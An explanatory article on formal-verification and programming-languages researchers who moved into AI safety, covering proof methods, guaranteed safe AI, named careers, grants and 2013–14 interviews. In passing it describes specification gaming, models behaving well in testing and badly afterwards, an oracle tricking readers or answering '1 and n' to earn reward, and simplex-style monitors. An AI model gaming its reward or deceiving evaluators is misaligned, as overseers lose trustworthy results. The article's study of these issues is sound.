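# Formal-methods and programming-languages researchers who moved into AI safety

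## The two research traditions and the terms they use

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system should do and proving that it does so. Engineers use them on compilers, operating-system kernels, aircraft controllers and cryptographic code, where even a rare error can do serious harm. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The two fields developed largely separately, with different training and different ideas of what counts as a result. Since about 2013, some researchers from software verification, theorem proving, programming languages and the control of physical systems have taken up problems from alignment. Nobody appears to have measured this movement systematically, so the evidence for it is a collection of named people, projects and grants.

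### The main families of formal methods

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs. *Formal methods + AI*, an undated essay from the American verification company Galois, points out that tests of complex software are always incomplete because there is always another scenario to try. Formal verification means proving that a model or implementation satisfies a specification in every case the model covers. In this tradition, a specification is a precise statement, in a formal logic, of the behaviour a system must have.

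*Formal Methods at the National Science Foundation*, a set of slides from the main American funder of academic computer science, lists topics as varied as semantics, types, logical solvers, model checking, theorem proving and program synthesis. Four families of methods matter most for the move into AI safety.

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL4, in which a person writes definitions, states a theorem and builds a proof. The person usually writes short commands called tactics, such as "argue by induction on this list", from which the software assembles a complete proof object. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of that object. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the engineering of verified software, treats this independent check as the distinguishing feature of a proof assistant. A bug in a tactic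 may waste time, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. Researchers in this family therefore count a theorem as a result once the kernel has checked it. Producing such a result is laborious because people must supply much of the argument.

SMT solving (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") is more automatic. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula, often one with arithmetic, true. To prove a property of some code, a verification tool translates the code into a formula, adds the negation of the property, and has the solver search for values that make both true at once. Take a function that returns the larger of x and y, and the claim that its result r is at least as large as each of them. The solver receives:

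((x > y and r = x) or (x ≤ y and r = y)) and (r < x or r < y)

No numbers satisfy this formula, so the claim holds for all numbers. If a function computes the midpoint (x + y)/2 on a machine that stores only whole numbers from −128 to 127, the claim that the midpoint lies between x and y is false. The solver finds a counterexample such as x = y = 100, where the sum, 200, wraps round to −56 and the midpoint comes out as −28. A result in this family is either a counterexample or the solver's report that none exists, but on hard formulas the solver may run indefinitely and return neither. Ringer and colleagues exclude the solver Z3 and the program verifier Dafny from their definition of a proof assistant; users of such tools generally trust a much larger body of code than a kernel.

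A model checker works on a description of a system as a set of states and the possible steps between them. Two traffic lights at a crossing, each red, amber or green, have nine joint states. The tool explores every state that the controller can reach and looks for one in which both lights are green. It can also check properties that unfold over time, such as whether every waiting car eventually gets a green light. When a property fails, the tool produces a trace, a sequence of steps leading to the failure that the user can replay. The number of states can make large systems difficult to check, since thirty yes-or-no variables already give about a billion. A proof also covers only the system as described, so it does not account for a faulty relay in the signal box if the description omits it.

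Cyber-physical systems, meaning software coupled to a physical process such as an aircraft or a power grid, have states that change continuously, so no tool can list them one by one. Researchers instead reason about differential equations, often using a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check and whose existence implies a property. Suppose a controller drives an error x towards zero according to dx/dt = −x, the error starts between −1 and 1, and an error of 2 or more in either direction is dangerous. One certificate is B(x) = x² − 1, which is zero or negative at every starting point and at least 3 at every dangerous point. Along any path, its rate of change is 2x·(−x) = −2x², which is never positive, so B cannot rise to 3 and the error never becomes dangerous. This proof depends on dx/dt = −x describing the machine well. The mathematical description of the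 environment that a safety proof depends on is called a world model, and people who verify controllers are used to arguing about whether theirs is good enough.

When these researchers compare verifiers, they ask whether each one is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it settles every question a user asks. No automatic tool can be both sound and complete for every program and every question about its behaviour, so tool builders who want guarantees usually give up completeness.

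A proof about a program needs a semantics, a mathematical account of what each construct in the language means, and programming-languages research supplies it. The field also studies type systems, which amount to small specifications that a compiler can check before the program runs. For example, a type checker can reject code that adds a number to a name. The field's characteristic results are theorems about whole languages, such as the guarantee that every program that passes the type checker avoids a certain class of error, and compilers shown to preserve the meaning of the programs they translate. Ringer and colleagues describe CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq, as a pivotal moment in program verification.

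### A sorting function and two gaps

Suppose a customer wants a sorting function and specifies that, for every input list, the output is in order. The textbook chapter *Insertion Sort* defines "in order" by three rules: the empty list is in order, any list with one element is in order, and a longer list is in order if its first element is no larger than its second and everything after the first element is in order. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies the customer's specification. The proof uses only the rule about the empty list, and any proof assistant will accept it.

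Requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input fixes the specification. The always-empty function now fails on any non-empty list. *Specifications for a Sorting Program*, a course text from the University of Texas, includes an exercise in which a program receives 7, 7, 2, 3, 6 and returns 2, 3, 5, 6, 7. The output is in order and has the right length, but it is missing a 7 and contains a 5 that was not in the input. A looser rule could require only that the input and output contain the same values, regardless of how often each appears. It would reject this output because of the 5, but it would accept 2, 3, 6, 7, which is missing a 7.

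Insertion sort meets the repaired specification, and a finite argument can prove this for infinitely many inputs. The program sorts everything after the first element, then inserts the first element in its proper place. The proof needs two lemmas: inserting a number into an ordered list gives an ordered list, and any insertion gives a rearrangement of the old list plus the new number. The program trivially sorts the empty list correctly. If it correctly sorts everything after the first element of a list, the lemmas imply that it correctly sorts the whole list. Every finite list can be built from the empty one by adding elements at the front, so the program sorts every finite list correctly.

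Suppose a programmer writes the insertion step so that it silently drops a number the list already contains. The proof then fails at the lemma about rearrangement. The specification-implementation gap is the difference between what a specification requires and what the program does, and a completed proof closes it.

The always-empty function has no such gap under the customer's original wording, since it meets every requirement in it. It fails because of the world-specification gap, the difference between the specification with its world model and what people need in reality. Proving that a program meets its specification does not close this gap, and even the repaired specification has one. Insertion sort takes time proportional to the square of the list's length in the worst case, and the specification does not cover running time, so a provably correct program may be useless on a list of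 a hundred million entries. The Texas specification also does not define which of two phone-book entries with the same name should come first.

*Insertion Sort* tells students that a proof cannot show that the specification is the right one, and quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." The chapter recommends stating a specification in two different ways and proving the versions equivalent. This helps catch mistakes in notation, but it does not reveal a requirement missing from both versions. Two equivalent definitions of "in order" both accept the empty list, so a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy either one.

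Large systems have many specifications, one at each boundary between layers. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay by a verification researcher, shows how these can conflict with an example from C. A program that reads the 101st element of a 100-element sequence has undefined behaviour, so the compiler may do anything with it. If the proof about the application assumes that such a read returns a harmless default value, the application and the compiler can each have a valid proof and still fail when combined. The essay proposes end-to-end verification, which means proving the application, compiler and hardware together in one system. Any disagreement between specifications that matters for the overall theorem then makes some part of the proof fail, and people need to trust only the top and bottom specifications. The researcher's own examples are modest, an Internet-connected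 light bulb and a garage-door opener. The essay compares the remaining problem, getting the top specification right, to making a wish to a genie, and treats it as closely related to alignment.

Even formal-verification researchers question how much of the world has a usable top-level specification. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that systems that are natural to specify, such as compilers and small operating-system kernels, are a tiny and unrepresentative niche.

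### What alignment researchers study

Alignment researchers mostly work outside that niche. They study trained neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights that no programmer wrote. A person chooses an objective function, which is a formula that scores the network's outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the score. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, uses "specification" for this choice of objective, so the word has two senses. Unlike a logical specification, which divides behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable, an objective function ranks them, and training pushes the network towards whatever ranks highest. When a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want, researchers call this specification gaming.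 The function that always returns an empty list is a simple example of a similar problem, though a person had to think of it, whereas training can find such solutions unprompted.

Most of what people want from these networks has no agreed formal statement. Galois gives the example of a vision system that must not mistake a stop sign for a tree. The system takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs a label, but nobody can write down which relationships among pixel values make a stop sign. Testing is also weak, because similar inputs may not give similar outputs. Noise too faint for a person to see can change the label from "dog" to "ostrich". Chatbots are harder still to specify, because the desired behaviour includes honesty, tact and refusal of harmful requests, and people disagree about all three.

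The field therefore covers several kinds of work. *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, covered methods that keep people involved in training, the question of whose values a system should follow, and the evaluation and oversight of models. *Proofs, Not Prayers*, an essay by an advocate of formal methods, describes alignment as adjusting weights to make bad behaviour less probable. It calls this effort flawed because the same skill at breaking into computers serves both a burglar and a bank's security engineer. The essay's description of alignment fits some training methods but leaves out most of the work on evaluation and oversight.

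Evidence in alignment research is mostly experimental. Researchers typically train or prompt a model, count how often some behaviour occurs, change one thing and count again. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent trials. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on its true rate of misbehaviour is still about 0.3 percent, since (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05, and the bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the trials. An alignment researcher may find this result useful, but a verification researcher will notice that it provides little evidence about how the model responds to a prompt chosen by an attacker.

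The fields also differ in their usual threat models. A threat model is a statement of who or what may cause harm, how, and with what abilities. Researchers who verify software typically worry about programmers' mistakes and outside attackers. Many alignment researchers also worry about the trained system itself, which might behave well during testing and badly afterwards.

The word "verification" also causes confusion. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), an issue of a newsletter on formal methods and AI safety, comments on a company that used the word both for checking a model's answers during reinforcement learning (training by reward) and for the kind of checking a type checker does. A type checker establishes a property for every run of a program, while comparing an answer with a known solution covers only one case.

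### Guaranteed safe AI

The main meeting point of the two traditions since 2024 has been a framework called guaranteed safe AI, which a group that included both verification and machine-learning researchers proposed that year. Its aim is a quantitative guarantee of safety, and it has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof certificate, open to audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In a simple form, the certificate would establish that

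Pr(system A violates specification S, according to world model W) ≤ ε

for some small number ε fixed in advance.

An automated insulin pump, a kind of device Galois has worked on, illustrates the parts. The world model would be equations for how a patient's blood glucose responds to insulin. The specification might require that glucose stay above a dangerous level, and the verifier would have to show that the pump's controller keeps it there for every patient the equations describe, with at most the stated probability of failure. Galois notes that glucose and insulin readings also reflect the hidden influence of meals, exercise and hormones. If the equations omit exercise, a patient who goes for a run may come to harm even though the certificate is still valid.

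So the framework puts the world-specification gap in two places where people can inspect it, the world model and the safety specification, and uses proof for the rest. Cyber-physical researchers will find this arrangement familiar, but the aim of applying it to AI systems with general abilities is new. The effects of these systems on the world are far harder to write down than a patient's response to insulin. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that the real world rarely fits the fully specified rules that formal proofs start from.

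### What counts as moving

A researcher can move into AI safety in three ways. The simplest is to change jobs, from a verification group to an alignment organisation or the safety team of an AI company. Another is to stay in the same post but change the aim of the work, as when a professor starts using the same tools to address harms from advanced AI. The third is to join a programme in which a funder or institute pairs people from the two fields. One person may do all three over a career.

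In each case the researcher or programme must state a motive related to alignment or catastrophic risk, which excludes much neighbouring work. For example, the National Science Foundation's *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)*, a call for proposals with deadlines from 2024 to 2026, says that formal-methods researchers and researchers in application areas "operate largely independently of one another". Its main grants, of up to $1 million over four years, require at least one investigator from each side. Machine learning has been an eligible area from the start, but the programme's stated purpose is correct and reliable computing in general. A team that uses such a grant to verify a car's vision network has done relevant research, but its members count as movers only if they also state a motive related to alignment or catastrophic risk. Older verification projects such as CompCert are included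 only as the source of methods that later movers used.

Some of the three ways of moving into AI safety are easier to document than others. Employment pages show a change of job and award lists show a joint grant, but when a researcher takes up a new aim in the same post, the only evidence may be the researcher's own description of the work. People applying for grants also have a reason to describe existing work in a funder's terms.

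## Who moved, according to careers, author lists and grants

According to public records, at least ten researchers have brought a background in formal methods or programming languages to AI safety. Four joined mainstream alignment teams, four are professors who stayed in their field and added safety as a goal, and two introduced proof assistants to alignment projects. The strongest evidence is theses and working tools, and the weakest is a signature on a joint paper.

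### Into mainstream alignment teams

Jan Leike has the best-documented start in verification. His old University of Freiburg page, *Jan Leike*, lists a 2013 master's thesis, three conference papers from 2013 and 2014, and a tool called Lasso Ranker that he wrote with the verification researcher Matthias Heizmann. Most of this work concerns termination, or whether a program eventually stops. A lasso program runs set-up code once and then repeats a single loop. To prove that the loop ends, a tool searches for a ranking function, a quantity that stays above a fixed bound while the loop runs and falls by at least a fixed amount on each pass.

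Suppose the set-up code sets y to 1, and the loop then replaces x with x − y while x is above 0. The tool starts from a template, f = ax + by + c, and uses a solver to find coefficients that make f a ranking function. Here a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0 work, since f is then x, which is positive whenever the loop runs and drops by 1 each time. The proof depends on the set-up code, because if y were −1, a positive x would grow and the loop would never end. *Ranking Templates for Linear Loops* (Leike and Heizmann, 2015) extended the method to loops that no single linear function can handle. One of its templates works in phases. If each round adds y to x and then subtracts 1 from y, x may grow at first, but y falls steadily until it is negative, and from then on x falls too. A ranking function is a certificate that a loop ends, like the function that certifies that a controller's error stays within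 bounds.

Leike moved to the Australian National University for a PhD in 2014 and soon took up new subjects. MaRDI's *Jan Leike*, a publication list from a German project on mathematical data, includes a 2015 paper on decision theory and a 2016 paper on Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction. He also still worked on termination for a time. Ultimate's *Lasso Ranker* page lists a 2016 preprint he wrote with Heizmann on proving that a loop runs forever. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and joined Anthropic in 2024.

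Rohin Shah moved into AI safety partway through his PhD. According to *Rohin Shah*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, he started in 2014 on program synthesis, in which a tool searches for a program that does what a user describes. He joined CHAI in his fourth year and later joined the technical safety team at Google DeepMind. CHAI describes his later interest as finding ways other than reward functions to specify good behaviour. In *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, a talk from the sixth year of his PhD, Shah suggested that "value learning", where a system infers what people want, might be better named "specification learning". He also described a search through Python programs that play noughts and crosses to explain how training could produce a system with a goal of its own. The suggested name and the example both fit a background in program synthesis, but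 they are weak evidence of its influence, because people without that background use the same ideas.

Evan Hubinger's link to programming languages is Coconut, a personal project that his CV says he began in October 2014, before he had finished school. The language adds features of functional languages, such as pattern matching, to Python and compiles to ordinary Python code. During an internship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the theory of alignment, he worked on a confidential type-theory project in the Lean proof assistant and began a paper on trained systems that become optimisers with objectives of their own. He returned to MIRI as a research fellow in 2019. *Evan Hubinger*, a profile from the alignment research training programme MATS, gives his post as head of Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic. His CV from the MIRI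 years lists no verification papers and no graduate degree, so he is better described as a language designer who entered alignment early than as a trained researcher who changed fields.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds came from software testing. He maintained Hypothesis, a Python library used by about a million developers, by his estimate in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A user writes a property, and the library searches for inputs that break it. If a sorting function always returns an empty list, and the property is that the output must rearrange the input, Hypothesis would quickly report a one-element list as a failure. This is testing, not proof, but Hypothesis can also pass some checks to an SMT solver, so it overlaps somewhat with verification. Hatfield-Dodds lists his PhD field as "learning / testing / verification" on his forum profile, *Zac Hatfield-Dodds*. By 2023 he led the assurance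 team at Anthropic, according to Software Engineering Radio's *Zac Hatfield-Dodds on Property-Based Testing in Python* (2023).

### Professors who added a safety aim

Of the professors who stayed in post, Alessandro Abate of Oxford states a safety aim most clearly. In *Alessandro Abate*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, he names formal verification as his background and describes his group's current work as safe reinforcement learning, which adds conditions that limit what the system may do. In one strand, the group writes those conditions as logical formulas. In another, it infers a person's goals from their behaviour when the task depends on past events as well as the present state. He wants the resulting systems to come with certificates, so he has applied methods from formal verification to a new kind of controller.

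Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley shows why such a move is hard to date. He and two colleagues published *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* in 2016 and revised it in 2022. Its goal is AI systems with strong assurances of correctness against mathematical requirements, a formal-methods aim that does not by itself involve alignment or catastrophic risk. The better evidence of a safety motive is that he co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which introduced guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* begins its account of the problem with the argument that advanced AI may threaten human survival. It also names Seshia's 2022 version and a 2021 agenda by Jeannette Wing of Columbia University among the central examples of its approach. Seshia and Wing had set out their programmes before the 2024 paper classed them as guaranteed safe AI.

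Wing first became known for work on specifying programs, and Clark Barrett at Stanford for work on SMT solvers. For both, the main evidence of a move is again the 2024 paper. Putting their names on it shows that they were willing to endorse its argument in public, but not how much their research changed.

Four of the same paper's 17 authors count as formal-methods researchers, meaning that they first became known for work on stating or proving properties of programs, hardware or controllers, and did that work before any on AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues list each author's employer but not their earlier field, so this classification relies on the authors' general publication records.

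| Earlier field | Authors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | Abate, Barrett, Seshia, Wing | 4 |
| Neighbouring fields | Halpern, Omohundro, Tan, Zhao | 4 |
| Machine learning and AI | Bengio, Russell, Szegedy | 3 |
| AI safety from the start, as researcher or organiser | Ammann, Goldhaber, Skalse | 3 |
| Physics or cognitive science | Tegmark, Tenenbaum | 2 |
| Neuroscience and software | Dalrymple | 1 |

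A looser rule could raise the count to eight by adding Joseph Halpern, known for the logic of knowledge, which researchers use to analyse protocols between computers; Steve Omohundro, who designed the programming language Sather; Tan Zhi-Xuan, who works with probabilistic programming languages; and Ding Zhao, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles. A little under a quarter of the authors came from formal methods by the strict rule, and a little under half by the looser one. Neither of the two lead authors, David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, came from the field. Christian Szegedy moved towards formal methods, from image recognition to the automatic translation of mathematics into formal proofs.

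### Proof assistants in alignment projects

Ramana Kumar did his early work in HOL4 and on CakeML, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. In 2015, while at Cambridge, he won a $36,750 grant from the Future of Life Institute for "Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning". An abstract that matches this title in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* explains the problem. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved the action safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule with the same proof system. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. This requires at least proving that the proof system is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove any action safe. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no sufficiently strong, consistent proof system can prove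 its own consistency.

Researchers had partial solutions on paper. The project planned to build toy agents that used them, and to encourage people who make proof assistants to support this kind of reasoning. Kumar and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI published a paper on it the same year. They implemented in HOL4 a form of the principle that whatever the system can prove is true. This required an extra assumption that very large infinite sets exist.

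Four years later Kumar applied verification to an alignment proposal more directly. An oracle AI only answers questions, but its answers can still change the world, for instance by tricking a reader. If these effects can increase its reward, it has a reason to aim for them. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed rewarding the oracle only when nobody sees the answer. In the workshop slides *Verification / Security / Containment*, Kumar (2019) specified a box that enforces this scheme on a toy task, splitting a number n into two prime factors, p and q. The box draws a random character. For half of the possible characters it prints the answer and gives no reward, and for the other half it erases the answer and gives a reward of 1 if p × q = n. Kumar put the specification through the CakeML tools and obtained a theorem about the final machine code.

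The proof closes the specification-implementation gap for the box, but the slide also contains an example of the world-specification gap. The reward depends only on whether p × q = n, so an oracle that answered "1 and n" would earn full reward without factorising anything, unless the code that reads the answer rejects it. Kumar was aware of the general problem, and in the same talk, which also covered a verified processor, he listed the formal requirements among the things that users still have to trust. He later worked on AI safety at DeepMind, where he and Leike co-wrote a 2020 article on specification gaming with others.

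Jason Gross also moved into AI safety from work on Coq. At MIT he worked on generating cryptographic code together with proofs that it was correct, and he later led a project to prove statements about small transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

### What two grant programmes paid for

Kumar's award came from the first large round of grants for AI safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the round's total at $7.1 million for 37 teams, while the institute's page on the programme gives $6.5 million, and the 37 awards in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. Judging by their titles, three of the awards are for verification. André Platzer, who verifies cyber-physical systems at Carnegie Mellon University, received $200,000 for faster verification of such systems when they include AI. Alex Aiken of Stanford received $100,813 for "Verifying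 Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems". With Kumar's grant, the third smallest of the 37, the verification awards total $337,563, or about 5 percent of the money.

The share depends on which grants are counted. Including Long Ouyang's $99,750 grant for a project on program synthesis would raise it to 6.5 percent. He planned to make a synthesis tool infer what its user meant, so that a request for a "word that starts with the letter a" would not just return "a". Ouyang was later the first author of OpenAI's main paper on training language models to follow instructions. Moshe Vardi, one of the best-known researchers in model checking, is also on the list, but his $69,000 was for a meeting on AI and the future of work. He would therefore be included only if the count were of verification researchers rather than verification projects.

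The institute did not favour proof over other methods. It gave Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA $196,650, almost as much as it gave Platzer. In their abstract, the applicants rejected formal proof as a way to keep self-improving machines safe. They argued that proofs depend on unrealistic assumptions about the world and run into paradoxes of self-reference, and they proposed to test small modifications against experience instead. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that added $1,186,000 to the round, wrote that it hoped to support experts from a variety of backgrounds because nobody could yet know which directions would matter. It also reported that organisers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and that some strong applicants withdrew between rounds. The grant sizes therefore reflect what applicants thought they could get as well as what reviewers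 valued.

Later government grants were larger. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a partnership with Open Philanthropy and the related foundation Good Ventures, invited proposals due in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF then announced $10.9 million in awards, and the trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that the money went to 11 projects. That is about $1 million each, nearly nine times the average verification award in 2015. One project combines reinforcement learning with perception through sensors and a specification that guides the training, which is close to the tradition of Abate and Platzer. Another builds on distributional reinforcement learning, a technique from machine learning in which a system predicts the whole range of rewards it might receive instead of only the average.

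For this programme, NSF asked for systems that are robust to extreme events and whose operators monitor them for unsafe behaviour, while Open Philanthropy, which recommended $5 million for it, filed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI. As with the NSF's Formal Methods in the Field grants, winning an award does not by itself mean that a researcher moved into AI safety. Grant totals are good evidence that money was available for this kind of work, but much weaker evidence that anyone changed their aims to get it.

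### Whether influential movers gave up verification

Leike and Shah are probably the best-known people on the list, and both now seem far from the work they were trained in. The record only partly supports the broader conclusion that the movers with the most influence on alignment were those who stopped doing verification.

Neither Leike nor Shah had an established career in the field to give up. Leike's published work on termination began with his master's thesis, and he changed universities within about a year of finishing it. Shah spent roughly three years of his doctorate on program synthesis. Hubinger used Lean at MIRI as an undergraduate and, according to his own profile, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *evhub*, maintained Coconut alongside his safety research there. Hatfield-Dodds is a partial counterexample. He was still publishing on testing tools in November 2025, when Hypothesis' *Articles*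 published a piece he co-wrote about a new one.

Career stage explains the pattern at least as well as influence does. The people who changed methods were students when they moved or soon afterwards. Abate, Barrett, Seshia and Wing were senior academics when they co-wrote the 2024 paper, and had good reason to keep using the techniques they knew best. Kumar and Gross fall in between, because both had substantial experience with proof assistants and used them on alignment questions before or alongside other work. Ten people are too few to separate the effects of age, employer and method.

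The result also depends partly on what "influential" means. If it means holding a senior post at an AI company, the test favours people who took up experiments on trained models, because that is most of what these companies' safety teams do. If it means shaping research agendas in universities or government programmes, Seshia and Wing rank high without having left formal methods. The careers show at most that people could reach senior alignment posts without continuing in verification, not that leaving it helped.

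These records would also probably miss a verification researcher who spent a year on alignment, found nothing useful to do and went back. Open Philanthropy said it could not share rejected proposals from the 2015 round, so nobody outside can tell whether many verification researchers applied and failed or hardly any applied. The biographies are mostly self-written, and repetition can make them look better supported than they are. The introduction to Shah's talk describes his move in nearly the same words as CHAI's page, so the two should count as one source.

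### What a proper count would need

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, could supply some of what is missing. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used it to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. On a hand-labelled sample, the search's false-positive rate for safety was 41.3 percent, so they had a language model check the 11,831 papers that passed, and it kept 6,442. They then scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, and drew a network linking coauthors.

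In that network, which covers authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of links stayed within one community. Only 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The second result is less clear because the figure for pairs of ethics authors was only 15.0 percent, so on this measure ethics researchers were further from one another than from safety researchers.

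Researchers cannot use the existing data to answer the same question about formal methods. Roytburg and Miller include "formal verification" and "mathematical guarantees" among their safety terms, so verification papers count as safety research and not as a separate group. None of the 12 conferences specialises in verification or programming languages. The period also starts too late to include Leike's termination papers, Shah's change of subject and Kumar's work with Fallenstein. The published version of the study, which Roytburg and Miller presented in 2026, links to their code, so another team could adapt the method.

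Such a team would need to follow people over time, because a network of co-authors shows who works together but not what they worked on before. It could start with everyone who published at conferences such as TACAS, POPL and ITP between 2010 and 2014, and record whether and when each person first wrote about alignment. That would give the missing denominator. A comparison group, such as database researchers from the same years, would show whether formal methods lost more people to AI safety than other parts of computer science did. The team would also have to include preprints and forum posts, which Roytburg and Miller left out and which contain much of the alignment literature. It would need to read the papers too, since keywords cannot separate the different senses of "verification" or reveal whether an author had a safety motive. Even then, the study would miss people who had not published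 at these conferences. It would include Leike, who presented a paper at TACAS in 2014, but not Hubinger, whose CV lists no paper at a conference of this kind.

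## Why they moved, in their own words

Researchers with a formal-methods background have given five main reasons for taking up AI safety: an analogy with safety-critical engineering, distrust of informal evidence, arguments about catastrophe, the prospect of funding or new users, and proofs becoming easier to produce. Most gave more than one. Some were answering a question that assumed they were concerned about AI safety, some were explaining their field to an interviewer, and others were arguing on a forum.

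### The interviews of 2013 and 2014

The earliest sustained contact appears to be a series of interviews that Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of MIRI, held with verification and security researchers in 2013 and 2014. MIRI was unsure how to approach these researchers. In a January 2014 conversation summarised by MIRI (2014), Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, told Muehlhauser that "cultural distance" might be a bigger obstacle than the number of steps in MIRI's arguments. Steinhardt's own argument would start with the harm that badly engineered systems do, add that people increasingly rely on autonomous ones, and conclude that researchers must learn to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a paper along those lines and that some people were not excited by the framing.

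In his interviews, he asked Kathleen Fisher, Emil Vassev, Gerwin Klein, André Platzer, Robert Constable, Benjamin Pierce and Michael Fisher about robots, space probes, operating systems and self-driving cars. He never asked them about human extinction or about a system that deceives its makers. Their answers are therefore good evidence of what they thought their methods could do, but not of whether advanced AI worried them.

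In *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Vassev, who worked on software for space agencies, described two cultures among AI scientists. Most of the machine-learning people he met wanted to build a working system first and make it safe near the end, while people who worked on safety-critical systems thought strong guarantees required designing for safety from the start. Vassev leaned towards the second group, but he warned that existing formalisms could not express ethics, feelings or cultural differences. When Muehlhauser asked what could replace "never injure a pedestrian", Vassev suggested narrower rules, such as slowing to 20 miles per hour near a school. Engineers would have to think of each dangerous situation in advance, and a proof would cover only the ones they had listed.

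Kathleen Fisher was then running a programme on secure vehicle software at DARPA, the American military research agency. Muehlhauser read her an engineer's remark that the thought of applying formal proofs to intelligent systems left him cold, because such systems change as they learn. Fisher suggested leaving the intelligent part unverified. In a simplex architecture, a monitor watches the intelligent controller and switches to a basic one if the system is about to leave a safe range. Engineers then need proofs only for the monitor, the switch and the basic controller, which Fisher thought was feasible with current technology.

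Klein, who had led the verification of the seL4 operating-system kernel, described the same design to Muehlhauser, using the example of a drone that flies home or lands when something goes wrong. He called it a good first step that would not work for everything. The design needs a safe range that a monitor can measure and a fallback that is always available, and it is hard to say what "landing" would mean for a system that gives advice or writes code.

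Klein also gave the bluntest warning of the series, arguing that nobody can verify the safety of a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected, because nobody knows what it will do. People would have to deal with it, he said, more as they would with another person than with a machine. He allowed that a system that does its own reasoning could be safe if someone showed that the reasoning was sound and explored what it implied in the situations the system would meet. He thought such systems were closer to science fiction than to reality. His argument does not depend on that judgement, which has dated.

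Constable, whose group at Cornell had built the proof assistant Nuprl, said in *Robert Constable on correct-by-construction programming* (Muehlhauser, 2014) that it does not necessarily make sense to build learning algorithms by proof, because people judge them by whether they perform well. His example was a program that had learned to translate formal mathematics into English. If the translation had to be right, he would probably not try to prove anything about the learning algorithm. He would capture the meaning of the English text and compare it with the original mathematics. This check needs an original to compare against, which an open-ended request to a chatbot does not provide.

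The most hopeful answer about general AI came from Michael Fisher of the University of Liverpool. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Muehlhauser asked whether a logical specification could still govern the top level of a system that approached human-like general reasoning, and Fisher thought it could. His design puts the high-level choices in a small "rational agent" that has explicit reasons for what it does, and leaves planning and control to separate modules below. He wanted to verify the agent's beliefs and intentions as well as its actions. For example, when a robot receives a request, there should be at least an 80 percent probability that it will believe someone has made the request and intend to reply within 30 seconds. But he said that researchers had not yet studied such combinations of logics in much detail, and that verifying very large agents was likely to be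 infeasible, so his approach depends on keeping the top layer small.

MIRI had consulted the people best placed to judge whether proof could make general AI safe. Four of the seven recommended proving properties of only a small component or a single output, which would avoid having to prove the whole system safe.

### Engineering practice and distrust of tests

The Future of Life Institute's profiles of researchers address motive more directly, because they include the standard question "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?" But someone who did not care would be unlikely to answer it, and its wording encourages agreement.

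In his reply to the Future of Life Institute, Alessandro Abate starts with aeronautics, space and critical infrastructure, where engineers routinely have to assure safety. He argues that AI now needs similar assurance, especially where machines interact with people, and that knowing what causes risk in those fields can help prevent harm from AI. He then says it is "perhaps draconian" to think about existential risks now, although engineers should be aware of where AI might lead. The question leaned the other way, so this reservation is more informative than agreement would have been.

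Linard Arquint, a verification researcher at the National University of Singapore, writes in the Future of Life Institute's *Linard Arquint* that formal methods teach people to distrust informal reasoning, because a system that "seems to work" may still have bugs that only a proof attempt would expose. He sees the same problem in AI, except that a mistake there could be irreversible.

Abate's argument holds even if catastrophe is remote, because self-driving cars and teams of robots need assurance anyway, while Arquint's call for urgency depends on the stakes being as high as he thinks. Arquint also admits that nobody has a formal specification of "beneficial" or a verification framework that could check one. He concludes that the field needs people who are comfortable with rigour and uncertainty. That is a stronger reason to recruit verification researchers than to expect their tools to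 work on the problem.

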